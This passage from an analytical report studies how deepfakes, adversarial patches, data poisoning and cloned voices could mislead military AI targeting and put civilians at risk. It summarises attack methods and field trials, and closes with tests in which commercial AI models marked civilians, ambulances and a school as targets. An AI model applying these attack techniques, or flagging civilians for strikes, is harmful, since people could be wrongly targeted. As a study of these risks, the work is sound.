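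The two kinds of attack can overlap, since a generated picture can also get a wrong label. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to find pictures that people and robust classifiers labelled differently. To measure the danger from deepfakes directly, researchers could add generated vehicles to genuine drone frames and count how often a detector gives them the same labels as real vehicles. They would then need to measure how often the system's other checks, including human reviewers, caught the fakes.

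### How generators make and edit pictures

Older fakes mostly came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN is two networks trained together. One generates pictures, the other classifies pictures as real or generated, and the first gradually learns to make pictures that the second mistakes for real ones.

Most current image generators use diffusion. During training, developers add noise to real pictures and teach a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text description. It can also edit a photograph by filling an area the user marks with new content that fits the surroundings, which researchers call inpainting. Some tools then redraw the whole picture, while others paste only the new part into the original. Splicing, an older technique, copies an object from one photograph into another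 and needs no AI.

For *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) made 30 altered satellite images by splicing and inpainting. They chose the location of each spliced object or inpainted area by hand so that it would look sensible, and they say this manual work prevents them from producing such images in large numbers.

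### Fake satellite images

*Deep fake geography* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to the problem. The team used CycleGAN, a type of GAN, which learned how one city looks from above and applied that look to the map of another. Binghamton University, where one of the team worked, describes a composite of Tacoma, Washington, with Seattle and Beijing. The team also proposed a way to detect such images. Their collection of 4,032 genuine and 4,032 fake images became a standard test for later detectors.

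In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained two detectors on this collection and a larger collection made with another GAN. The better detector classified 95.11% of the test images correctly, and the other 87.02%. Yerzhanuly also cites an earlier detector that reached 99.5% on the same two collections. But the test fakes came from the same generators as the training fakes, so a detector could score well by recognizing patterns specific to those generators. The weaker of the two new detectors also mistook some genuine images of deserts and cloudy seas for fakes.

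In *GDD*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this success carries over to other image collections. They trained five detectors on the 2021 collection. The detectors correctly classified about 98% to 100% of other images from that collection, but averaged only 50% to 70% on three different collections, where guessing would get 50%.

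They then built a more varied collection, with genuine images from six sources and fakes from eight recent generators, some of them general-purpose and not specially trained on overhead images. They trained the detectors on part of this collection and tested them on familiar material, on fakes from new generators, and on new fakes mixed with genuine images from new sources. The last two columns of the table split the results of the third test.

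| Detector | Familiar material | New generators | New generators and sources | Genuine images accepted | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 93% | 72% |
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 82% | 79% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% | 54% | 83% |

The best score fell from 99% to 82%, and the detector that scored 82% still missed more than a quarter of the fakes. Each detector caught the same share of fakes in the third test as in the second, to the nearest percentage point. So where accuracy fell further in the third test, it was because the detector rejected more genuine images. Co-SPY accepted 89% of genuine images from familiar sources but only 54% from new ones. An army that used such a detector on pictures from a new satellite might discard almost half of the real ones.

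These figures are for images that a generator made from scratch. For edited images, such as one with a launcher added beside the barn, Arndt and colleagues tested programs that mark which pixels someone has changed, and scored them by F1 calculated over pixels. TruFor scored 0.951 on an older collection after training on it, but the same trained version scored 0.266 on the new collection. Training on the new collection raised this to 0.795. Objects copied within an image and pictures that a generator had completely redrawn remained the hardest to mark. The researchers did not test these programs on new kinds of editing, so the scores may overstate how well the programs would mark changes made with a forger's latest tool.

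### The Google Earth image generator

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator, Nano Banana 2, to its satellite map service, Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place, describe a change and get a picture of the place with that change. Henk van Ess, a specialist in checking online sources, soon used it to generate images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater in Gaza. Matt Korda's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, shows a genuine Russian missile silo beside one that he generated.

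Google replied that every image carried SynthID, a hidden watermark that anyone could check, and that it blocked harmful topics. Korda objected that people who see a picture online will rarely check it, and that the critics' examples showed how little Google was blocking. The next day, Google withdrew the feature until it could add stronger safeguards. According to PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026), Google also pointed out that other users never saw the generated images in Google Earth's main view. The fakes would therefore not have reached software that takes pictures directly from that view, though they could have reached software that collects screenshots from social media.

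Withdrawing the feature made such fakes less convenient to produce, but The Decoder's *Google handed users the easiest possible tool for fake satellite imagery* notes that anyone can still edit a Google Earth screenshot with other software. *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* (anlen and Gregory, 2026) describes an earlier example from the 2026 Iran war, when a fake made from genuine Google Earth imagery of a US naval base in Bahrain spread online.

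Korda does not expect such images to influence targeting on their own. He worries more about panic, public opinion and armies using the images to excuse what they have done. In his example, an army bombs a school and then produces an image showing suspicious tunnels under it. His view about targeting is a judgement, not a test result, but he gave it while arguing that the feature was dangerous. It also fits systems that combine several sources, where one false picture might not be enough to put a place on a target list.

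### Detectors outside the laboratory

Researchers have tested detectors of fake faces more than detectors of fake satellite images, and the face detectors also perform worse outside the laboratory. Researchers often report a detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one detector with an AUC of about 0.99 on two laboratory collections and about 0.80 on WildDeepfake, a collection gathered from the internet.

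*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger fall. The team collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, and traced their origins to decide which were fake. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of freely available detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Their AUC had been close to 1, so they lost nearly all of their ability to identify fakes. The highest AUC on the 2024 material was 0.58.

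This collection is probably harder than ordinary online material, since people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. Chandra and colleagues also removed images and videos without realistic faces, so the results provide little evidence about pictures of vehicles or buildings.

Some of the poor performance was avoidable. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, note that three free detectors reached only 61% to 69% accuracy on this collection even after further training, compared with 82% for the best commercial one. They raised the accuracy of one of these simple designs from 63% to 81% by choosing better training settings. Chandra and colleagues argue that a detector should be right at least 90% of the time, because when a second person checked a sample of their labels, the two disagreed on less than 10% of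 the items. No commercial system in their test reached that accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 systems on 100 images chosen to be difficult. Commercial services typically did best, followed by general-purpose AI models that can interpret pictures, and then free detectors, although the best free detectors did as well as the best general-purpose models. Because 79 of the images were fake, a program that called every image fake would be 79% accurate but useless. Only 21 images were genuine, so a single mistake on one of them changes the share of genuine images that a detector accepts as genuine by almost five percentage points.

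Some detectors in that test gave fakes higher scores than genuine images but made many mistakes at the threshold their makers had set. A buyer could fix this by choosing a new threshold, but would need a good sample of the material the detector will be used on, which an army may not have before a war begins. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which covers real political deepfakes, concludes that detectors from universities and governments are not yet ready for direct use.

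### Changes that defeat a detector

A deepfake detector is a classifier, so an attacker who has its parameters can calculate which small changes to a fake would make the detector classify it as real. Deshmukh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such changes defeated detectors that otherwise performed well.

Much cruder changes can also work. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 deepfake images and tested several detectors on them. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60, and the worst had 0.50. Ordinary JPEG compression or sharpening software could make the results significantly worse. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, hosts the study's code and has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, other studies have had similar results, and many websites compress every picture users upload. A fake that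 reaches an army through social media may therefore be harder to detect even if nobody has tried to hide it.

Clubic's *Le nouvel outil d'IA de Google Earth est déjà détourné* reports that van Ess's website, Digital Digging, got an altered Google Earth video past a commercial detector made by Hive, though one case doesn't show how often the detector fails.

An attacker who wants a fake launcher to reach a target list needs the deepfake detector to classify the picture as real and the object detector to identify the launcher. Changes that hide a generator's traces might also blur the launcher. None of these studies tested both models together, so their results do not show how often a fake would fool both.

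The opposite attack could also harm civilians. If someone altered a genuine photograph of children outside a house until the detector flagged it as fake, the army could lose evidence that civilians lived there. Arndt and colleagues found that detectors flag many genuine images as fake even without an attack, so an army that automatically deleted every flagged image would lose some real evidence.

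### Cloned voices

Speaker-recognition software turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and compares it with a stored list for a known person. If the two lists are similar enough, it reports a match. Someone who clones a voice is trying to produce such a match. If an army identifies people from intercepted calls, a successful clone could lead it to attribute words to a civilian who never spoke them.

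The audio tests by Chandra and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They measured how well software distinguishes synthetic speech from human speech, using recordings in 42 languages. The 48% fall in AUC means a free detector would offer little protection against current clones. The audio labels are also less certain than their other labels. When the researchers could not trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if they heard signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This probably makes commercial detectors look more accurate than they are, because fakes that those detectors miss are less likely to be labelled fake.

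A cloned voice has to get past both speaker recognition and the detector, so the detector's failure rate alone doesn't show how often clones succeed. If, hypothetically, speaker recognition accepted 80% of clones and the detector missed half of those, 40% would get through both. The acceptance rate matters as much as the detector's miss rate, and it depends on the recording. A phone line removes some of the sound, which could hide the traces of synthesis but could also weaken the match.

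### Generated pictures in training sets

Generated images can get into a training set by accident. One public collection, DM-AER, contains a million fake overhead images and 140,000 genuine ones. Its makers label the fakes clearly, but the labels could get lost when people copy the images elsewhere. A developer who collects images from the web could then mistake the fakes for images of real places.

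Such pictures are not always harmful. The network that leads the leaderboard for robust CIFAR-10 classification learned partly from synthetic pictures, and developers may use generators deliberately when they have few real examples. But a model may learn patterns peculiar to the generator. Arndt and colleagues compared the features of several collections and found that the fakes in two older ones formed only one to three separate clusters, while the fakes from their own eight generators were spread much more widely. A model trained on the clustered fakes would learn from a narrow range of pictures.

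If most fighters in generated training images wear the same kind of scarf, for example, a classifier may learn to treat the scarf as a sign of a fighter. It could then mistake civilians who wear one for fighters, although nobody intended it. The mechanism is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it.

An attacker could also deliberately poison training data with generated pictures. Targeting a chosen group takes many mislabelled pictures of that group, and a generator can supply them, so the attacker doesn't have to find real photographs. This makes the attack easier, but the attacker still has to get the pictures and their false labels into the training set.

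A developer might try to remove generated pictures from a training set with a detector. If the set had 10,000 pictures, 100 of them generated, a detector that performed as well as DINOv3-sup did on new generators and sources would catch 72 of the fakes and miss 28. It would also flag 693 genuine pictures, so more than nine out of ten flagged pictures would be real. Deleting every flagged picture without a human check could leave the set with fewer examples from unusual places or sensors, which are already the hardest for a model to learn.

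### Watermarks and signed files

Some companies mark the pictures they generate. SynthID hides a faint pattern in the pixels, and a matching program looks for it later. According to Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website*, a tool that only looks for a watermark should never flag a genuine picture. But in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool had flagged five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the posters said they were not. Google then updated the tool. The posters' word is not proof, since someone may have used an editing app without realising that it contained AI, but users cannot treat a positive result as certain.

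Tests of watermark checks for generated pictures have had mixed results. According to PetaPixel, the BBC found that SynthID worked on fakes made in Google Earth, but it could also trick Gemini, the chatbot Google had recommended for checking, into saying the pictures were real. Clubic reports that when the news agency Reuters cropped 40 pictures from a Meta generator, Meta's watermark check identified only 18 of them (45%).

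Users can learn much less from a missing watermark than from one that is present. Google's tool cannot recognise pictures from companies that do not use SynthID. Xataka's *Google abre SynthID* reports that OpenAI, which does use it, warns that a file with no watermark may still come from its generators, for instance if someone has damaged the watermark or used an older model.

If 100 of 1,000 pictures are fake and 60 of the fakes carry a watermark that a tool can read, removing those 60 leaves 40 fakes among 940 pictures. The chance that a remaining picture is fake falls from 10% to about 4%. But if all the forgers use generators that add no watermark, the tool finds nothing and the chance stays at 10%. An enemy who wants to deceive an army has good reason to choose such a generator. In August 2026, the European Union began requiring new generators to add machine-readable marks, but people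 can still use old ones.

Signed provenance lets people show where a genuine file came from. The main standard, Content Credentials, attaches a digitally signed record of origin to a file. If anyone changes the picture without signing it again, the signature no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a certain key signed this exact file, but not that the scene was real, since a signing camera can photograph a fake on a screen.

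Deshmukh and colleagues point out that signatures and watermarks depend on people choosing to use them, and that neither helps with the huge number of unmarked files already in circulation. None of the tests described here measured how often Content Credentials survive copying and uploading. An army could sign the frames from its own drones and reject any frame without a valid signature, which would make it harder to insert a fabricated frame into the feed. If it applied the same rule to posts by nearby civilians, it would also lose the genuine posts that carry no signature.

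## Physical and field trials

In a physical trial, the attacker can change an object or a scene but cannot edit the camera's recording, which the model then labels. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial examples on paper and found that some still fooled the model when photographed with a phone from almost directly in front. Other researchers soon found that examples made in the usual way failed when the camera moved.

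### A turtle labelled as a rifle

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made objects that fooled a classifier from most angles. They altered the colours of a model turtle, 3D-printed it, and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. A standard ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and got it right in 2. The classifier always recognised a turtle printed without the alterations. They also altered a baseball to register as "espresso", which it did in 59 of 100 photographs.

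The turtle is a real false positive because the classifier labelled a harmless object as a weapon. Athalye and colleagues picked "rifle" at random, not because it was an easy label. In a computer simulation with ten objects and 20 random target labels for each, the classifier gave the altered objects the intended label in 83% of views on average, although the rate varied a lot between objects.

Other conditions favoured the attack. Athalye and colleagues knew all the classifier's parameters. They designed the pattern for a narrow range of camera distances, with the farthest only 1.2 times the nearest, so the turtle always took up a similar share of the picture. The classifier also had to give each photograph one of 1,000 labels, whereas an object detector can return no detection. They also made the turtle themselves, which an attacker could rarely do with a civilian's belongings.

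### Patches that hide a person

Most later physical attacks were meant to make a detector miss something. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of the body. Their target, YOLOv2, gives each possible box one score for containing any object and another for each label. They designed some versions of the patch to lower the object score, some to lower the "person" score, and some to lower the product of the two.

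The researchers pasted the patches digitally into photographs of pedestrians and counted how many people the detector still found. The patch that lowered the object score worked best, reducing detections from 100% to 26%. The starting figure is 100% because they used the detector's results on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers. A square of random noise reduced detections to 87%, so covering part of the body accounts for about 13 points of the 74-point loss.

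The printed patch was tested less strictly, by filming people with it and looking at the results. It seemed to work well if the person held it in the right place, but the paper gives no success rate. The patches also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

In one failed attempt, patches that lowered the detector's "person" score tended to make it report some other object. One patch came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. A pattern can therefore add a false detection as well as remove a true one, at least when someone pastes it into a digital image.

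The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes later patches for T-shirts and for the face, arms and legs. It also reports that one patch cut a YOLO detector's mean average precision from 65.70% to 0.02%. This score runs from 0% to 100% and measures how well a detector finds objects and labels them correctly.

### What a camera does to a pattern

A camera can cancel the aligned pixel changes of a digital attack by blending neighbouring points of the pattern. If one point is eight brightness steps too bright and the next is eight steps too dark, the camera records no change when both fall on the same pixel.

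Distance makes this worse. Suppose a drone at 100 feet films a strip of ground 40 metres wide, and each frame is 1,920 pixels across. A 40-centimetre patch covers about 19 pixels from side to side. At 400 feet it covers fewer than five and loses most of its detail. A flat pattern seen from 60 degrees to one side looks half as wide, and folds in cloth distort it further. Sun and shade change its brightness, and cameras add noise.

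Printing introduces further errors. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors even in good commercial 3D prints. Thys and colleagues designed their patches to avoid colours that an ordinary printer cannot reproduce and to have smooth colour transitions.

To make a pattern that survives all this, Athalye and colleagues used a method they call Expectation Over Transformation. It simulates many viewing conditions and looks for one pattern that does well across them:

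choose x′ to maximise the average of log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))

Here x is the original object's colouring, x′ is the altered version, and y is the label the attacker wants. Each t is a random combination of conditions, such as a rotation, a shadow and camera noise. P is the probability the classifier gives to y, d measures the visible difference between x and x′, and λ is the weight given to that difference.

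The logarithm heavily penalises a pattern that fails badly in some conditions. Suppose one pattern gives the wanted label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.05 in two others, while a second gives it 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The first has an average log-probability of −2.0 and the second −0.4, so the method selects the second.

The wider the range of conditions in which a pattern must work, the larger the change usually has to be, which makes the pattern easier for people to notice. The method may also fail in conditions the attacker did not simulate, and the attacker cannot choose where a drone flies.

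### The RAND study

In 2022, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, examined whether attacks like these would be practical in war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined American forces using cameras, radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable enemy asset. In this scenario, AI analyses each source, other software combines the results, and people review any detection.

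The enemy in this scenario could hide the asset or use decoys to cause false detections. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding, and left decoys for future work because of limited time, limited resources and their sponsor's preference. This greatly limits what the study can show about civilians. Its main conclusion, that such attacks pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies, concerns false negatives. The study mentions false positives mainly as a way to waste reviewers' time.

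They first tested how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge of the target network. They trained a small network to label CIFAR-10 pictures with 73% accuracy, then attacked it with the single-step gradient sign method. When the attacker lacked the network's parameters, they used a substitute network.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
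| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so with accuracy down to 18%, even the least informed attacker made the network nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that the substitute closely resembled its target. When they blurred the pictures used to train the substitute, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. Blurring changes the pictures only mildly, so the 18% figure probably overstates the damage an outsider could do to a military model.

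They also tried two defences. The first split the training data among three networks and kept two in reserve in case the enemy stole the one in use. Each network learned from less data, and accuracy under attack fell to between 10% and 12%. The second shuffled the pixels of every picture in a secret way, which weakened the attacks but reduced the network's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

### A Jeep filmed from a drone

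For the field trial, Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patches to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others along its route. A professional drone photographer filmed the Jeep driving through desert and dense foliage, from heights of up to 400 feet. The researchers knew everything about the three detectors they were attacking, and used Athalye and colleagues' method to make a patch that would tolerate changes in size.

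Detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three detectors when patches were added digitally to the pictures they had trained on. The printed patches had much less effect. At about 100 feet, some made a detector draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Above that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer capture their patterns clearly. The study illustrates this with sample frames but gives no detection rates for the printed patches, so it is hard to say how well they worked at lower heights.

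The detectors made mistakes even without a patch. One of the two trained on satellite images of towns often labelled the Jeep as a building.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against a distant aircraft, which they reason would rule out patches on vehicles. But the 100-foot limit applies only to their camera and patches. A longer lens would magnify the patch along with the Jeep, and a detector that needs a close view to label a person would also get a close view of any pattern nearby. A small attack drone may also come within 100 feet of its target.

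The study recommends processing each picture at several sizes and comparing the results, because a pattern that works at one size will probably fail at another. It also points out that an army that discovers a patch can easily train its model to ignore it.

### One correct frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues argue that a moving vehicle could not hide even with a patch that worked 99% of the time. The detector would still recognize the vehicle in one frame in 100, or about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. Good software could use these detections to follow it.

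This assumes, as a note in the study states, that errors in different frames are unrelated. Errors in successive frames are probably related, because a vehicle travelling at 30 miles an hour moves only about 45 centimetres between frames, so the angle, light and distance hardly change. In the Jeep trial, whether the patches worked depended largely on the drone's height, which also changes little from one frame to the next.

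If errors are correlated, one frame in 100 is still correct on average, but the correct frames come in groups with long gaps between them. With independent errors, the chance of staying hidden for a minute is 0.99 to the power of 1,800, or about one in 70 million. If all the frames within each second have the same result, the chance is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. If all the frames in the minute have the same result, it is 99%. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the view changes, which the frame rate does not measure.

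The same arithmetic puts the person in view at greater risk from false positives. If a detector processing 30 frames per second wrongly labels a van as a military vehicle in 1% of frames, it makes that error once every 3.3 seconds on average. An army could reduce such errors by requiring at least ten matching detections in a second. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten in any given second is less than one in a trillion, but if all 30 frames give the same result, it is still 1%. The rule would remove brief errors but not persistent ones, which a painted pattern or an unusual load on a roof would probably cause.

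### Road signs and cars that remember them

Researchers have tested traffic-sign recognition systems more openly than military systems. *Rogue Signs* (2018) showed that altering innocuous signs could make a recognition system mistake them for traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked how widely such attacks work by reproducing three published methods for hiding signs and trying them on four recent car models from leading brands. The cars' software was secret, so they built the attack patterns on two public detectors and relied on them transferring to the cars. They drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres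 from a stop sign or a 25-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

Only 2 (6.7%) of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign worked. The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on academic models. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, and the attacks worked in all three runs. One used a method with a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its original paper, so a commercial product can be easier to fool than a laboratory model.

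Three runs is a small sample, since an attack that worked half the time would still fail all three in one test out of eight. But every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, which suggests that repeated observations in the same conditions tend to give the same result.

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for the failures. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Because these cars remember a sign until they pass it, an attacker trying to hide one has to succeed every time the car might detect it, whereas one success is enough to create a false sign.

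Wang and colleagues proved that when a car remembers each sign it detects, hiding a sign is never easier than creating a false one. For example, if a car has five independent chances to detect a sign and an attack works half the time at each, the attack will hide a sign throughout in only 3.1% of approaches but create a false one in 96.9%. Their road tests covered only hiding, so the low success rate is not evidence that false signs would also fail.

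A target list that keeps each entry until someone removes it would have the same weakness. One misclassified frame could add a civilian vehicle, which might stay on the list even if the system classified it correctly in a hundred later frames. How military systems handle old detections therefore matters as much as their accuracy on a single image.

### Radar and recorded speech

RAND's other two tests were simulations. For radar, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images. They then simulated a one-foot corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that appears as a bright spot, at the centre of each vehicle. Mean average precision fell from 57% to 32%, but recovered to 56% when they retrained the detector on images with reflectors.

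Randomly placed reflectors did not change the original score, which is weak evidence that the detector seldom mistook a bright spot on empty ground for a vehicle. The study does not report the same check after retraining, when the detector had learned to expect a vehicle under a reflector. A developer using this defence would need to check that it did not create false detections.

In a test concerning intercepted communications, researchers ran speaker-identification software on recordings of 100 people speaking Mandarin Chinese. They compared a sophisticated attack, which adds faint calculated noise, with three crude changes.

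| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Sophisticated attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the crude changes did more damage than the sophisticated attack, and a 10% cut in the sampling rate caused many errors without listeners noticing the change. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the sophisticated attack was built to fool transcription software. It can make that software output a sentence the attacker chose. In one trial, the software transcribed a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although people heard the original words.

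The attacker needed full knowledge of the transcription model and had to edit the recording directly. When Zhang and colleagues sent recordings by radio, static prevented the software from properly transcribing either the altered or the unaltered ones. They cite a newer attack on speaker recognition that worked through the air 70% to 100% of the time, but it was tested in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the loudspeaker.

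The crude changes to the audio also resemble the distortion caused by poor reception, which could therefore lead to similar mistakes without an attacker. Because this software chooses from a list of known speakers, some of its mistakes would attribute one person's words to another.

### Combining several sensors

A patch that fools a camera will not fool a radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors, known as sensor fusion. They did not test a combined system. They based the recommendation on the differences between sensors, earlier research showing that groups of models resist attack better than single models, and an interview with an expert.

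How well sensor fusion protects civilians depends on the rule for combining detections. In a hypothetical example, three sensors each miss 20% of real targets and raise a false alarm for 5% of harmless objects, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for reporting a target | False alarms | Missed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| At least two detect it | 0.7% | 10.4% |
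| All three detect it | 0.01% | 48.8% |

An army worried about hidden enemies would prefer the first rule, which nearly triples the false alarms of a single sensor. Under that rule, an attacker who wants a false positive would need to fool only the weakest sensor. The second rule is much safer for civilians, provided that the sensors are independent and all bear on the same question, which they often do not. If a camera mislabels a farmer's pickup as an armed vehicle, radar can confirm that a vehicle is there without showing whose it is. A thermal camera likewise detects a warm body, whether it belongs to a farmer or a fighter.

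Sensors can also fail together, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with an accident that involved no attacker. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Zhang and colleagues' reading of the official investigation, the software relied on one sensor after another as detections appeared, rather than combining them.

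In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded her past positions, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. By the time it identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems had failed to identify her, so a majority vote would have failed too. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and investigators reported that the change would have prevented the collision.

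Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems do the same and keep a continuous record of each object, whatever its current label. A system can safely store where an object has been, but the car that stores false signs shows the risk of also holding on to the first label, because later and better views then cannot correct a mistake.

### Tests by the Pentagon's research agency

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on these problems. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme produced a platform for testing defences, a software toolbox, training material and APRICOT, a collection for studying how physical patches affect object detectors. DARPA's summary gives no figures for how well any defence worked. In March 2024, an official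 said the agency had passed defensive technology from the programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* says the team is needed because attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. This lack of evidence does not mean that the systems are safe.

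SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, then a similar stage with drones. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says earlier work focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. The red team will receive different amounts of information about each system, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The team must also consider several sensors at once: cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. The exercises could therefore test combined sensors, which the RAND study did not.

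No results from the exercises appear to be public as of October 2026. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) set a May 2025 deadline for proposals and a 24-month length, so the programme should run until at least mid-2027. Kitware, a software company with a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for the programme, has described its task but no findings. The ground vehicles use AI to navigate rough country, and Bastian mentions jobs such as resupply and casualty evacuation. Tests of whether the vehicles can be led off course would not measure how often a targeting system labels a civilian as a fighter.

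## Tests of how machines and reviewers label civilians

Measuring how much harm manipulation adds requires knowing how often a system labels civilians as targets when nobody has interfered with it. Armed forces do not appear to publish this rate for their own classifiers. The closest public evidence comes from tests of commercial AI models, which people could misuse for targeting, and from experiments on how people respond to a machine's advice.

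### Commercial models on a simulated battlefield

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three tests of general-purpose AI models. A user sends the model a picture and a written request, and it replies in text, which can include the coordinates of a box around each object. Unlike a classifier, the model has no fixed list of labels, so the wording of the request can change the answer. The tests covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

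For the first test, Vals AI built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. It contained trenches, villages, armoured vehicles and soldiers, along with civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. The researchers set up almost 200 camera views imitating three kinds of drone and asked the models to mark the military targets in each picture. Because they had built the scene, they knew who each figure was meant to be, which is rarely true of real drone footage. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports nearly 400 simulations.

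Vals AI reports that the models "often" marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets. In one scene, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. After a standard request, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of responses, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 78%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 71% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36%, according to the same article.

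These percentages count any marked object, including real tanks, so they are not false positive rates. A model that marked one tank in every picture and never marked a civilian would score 100%. A false positive rate would be the number of civilians marked divided by the number shown. The model clearly erred in marking 14 civilians in one scene, but that count means little without the number of civilians it left unmarked.

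In the second test, a model received pictures from an observer drone and reported whether a person was visible. Each positive report led to a simulated strike, and the model then received a picture of the aftermath. Most models kept reporting people. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 identified two small children and four adults, all civilians or surrendering soldiers, before it stopped. Its reports were correct, but the rest of the imaginary system treated every person as a target. A detector can therefore identify people without error and still contribute to attacks on civilians.

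### A school beside a military compound

The third test used real satellite pictures from 2024 and 2025 of Minab, in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military compound. A US strike hit the school in February 2026. By the time the pictures were taken, a wall had separated the two sites for years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Vals AI asked each model to identify military targets, sometimes with a limit of three, and counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

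Each model had 32 trials with the standard request. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them (69%), double the rate of any model from another company. GPT-6.1 Sol and OpenAI's two other models never marked it. Reframing the request raised the rates, including those of the OpenAI models, so those models may have declined the standard request rather than recognised a school.

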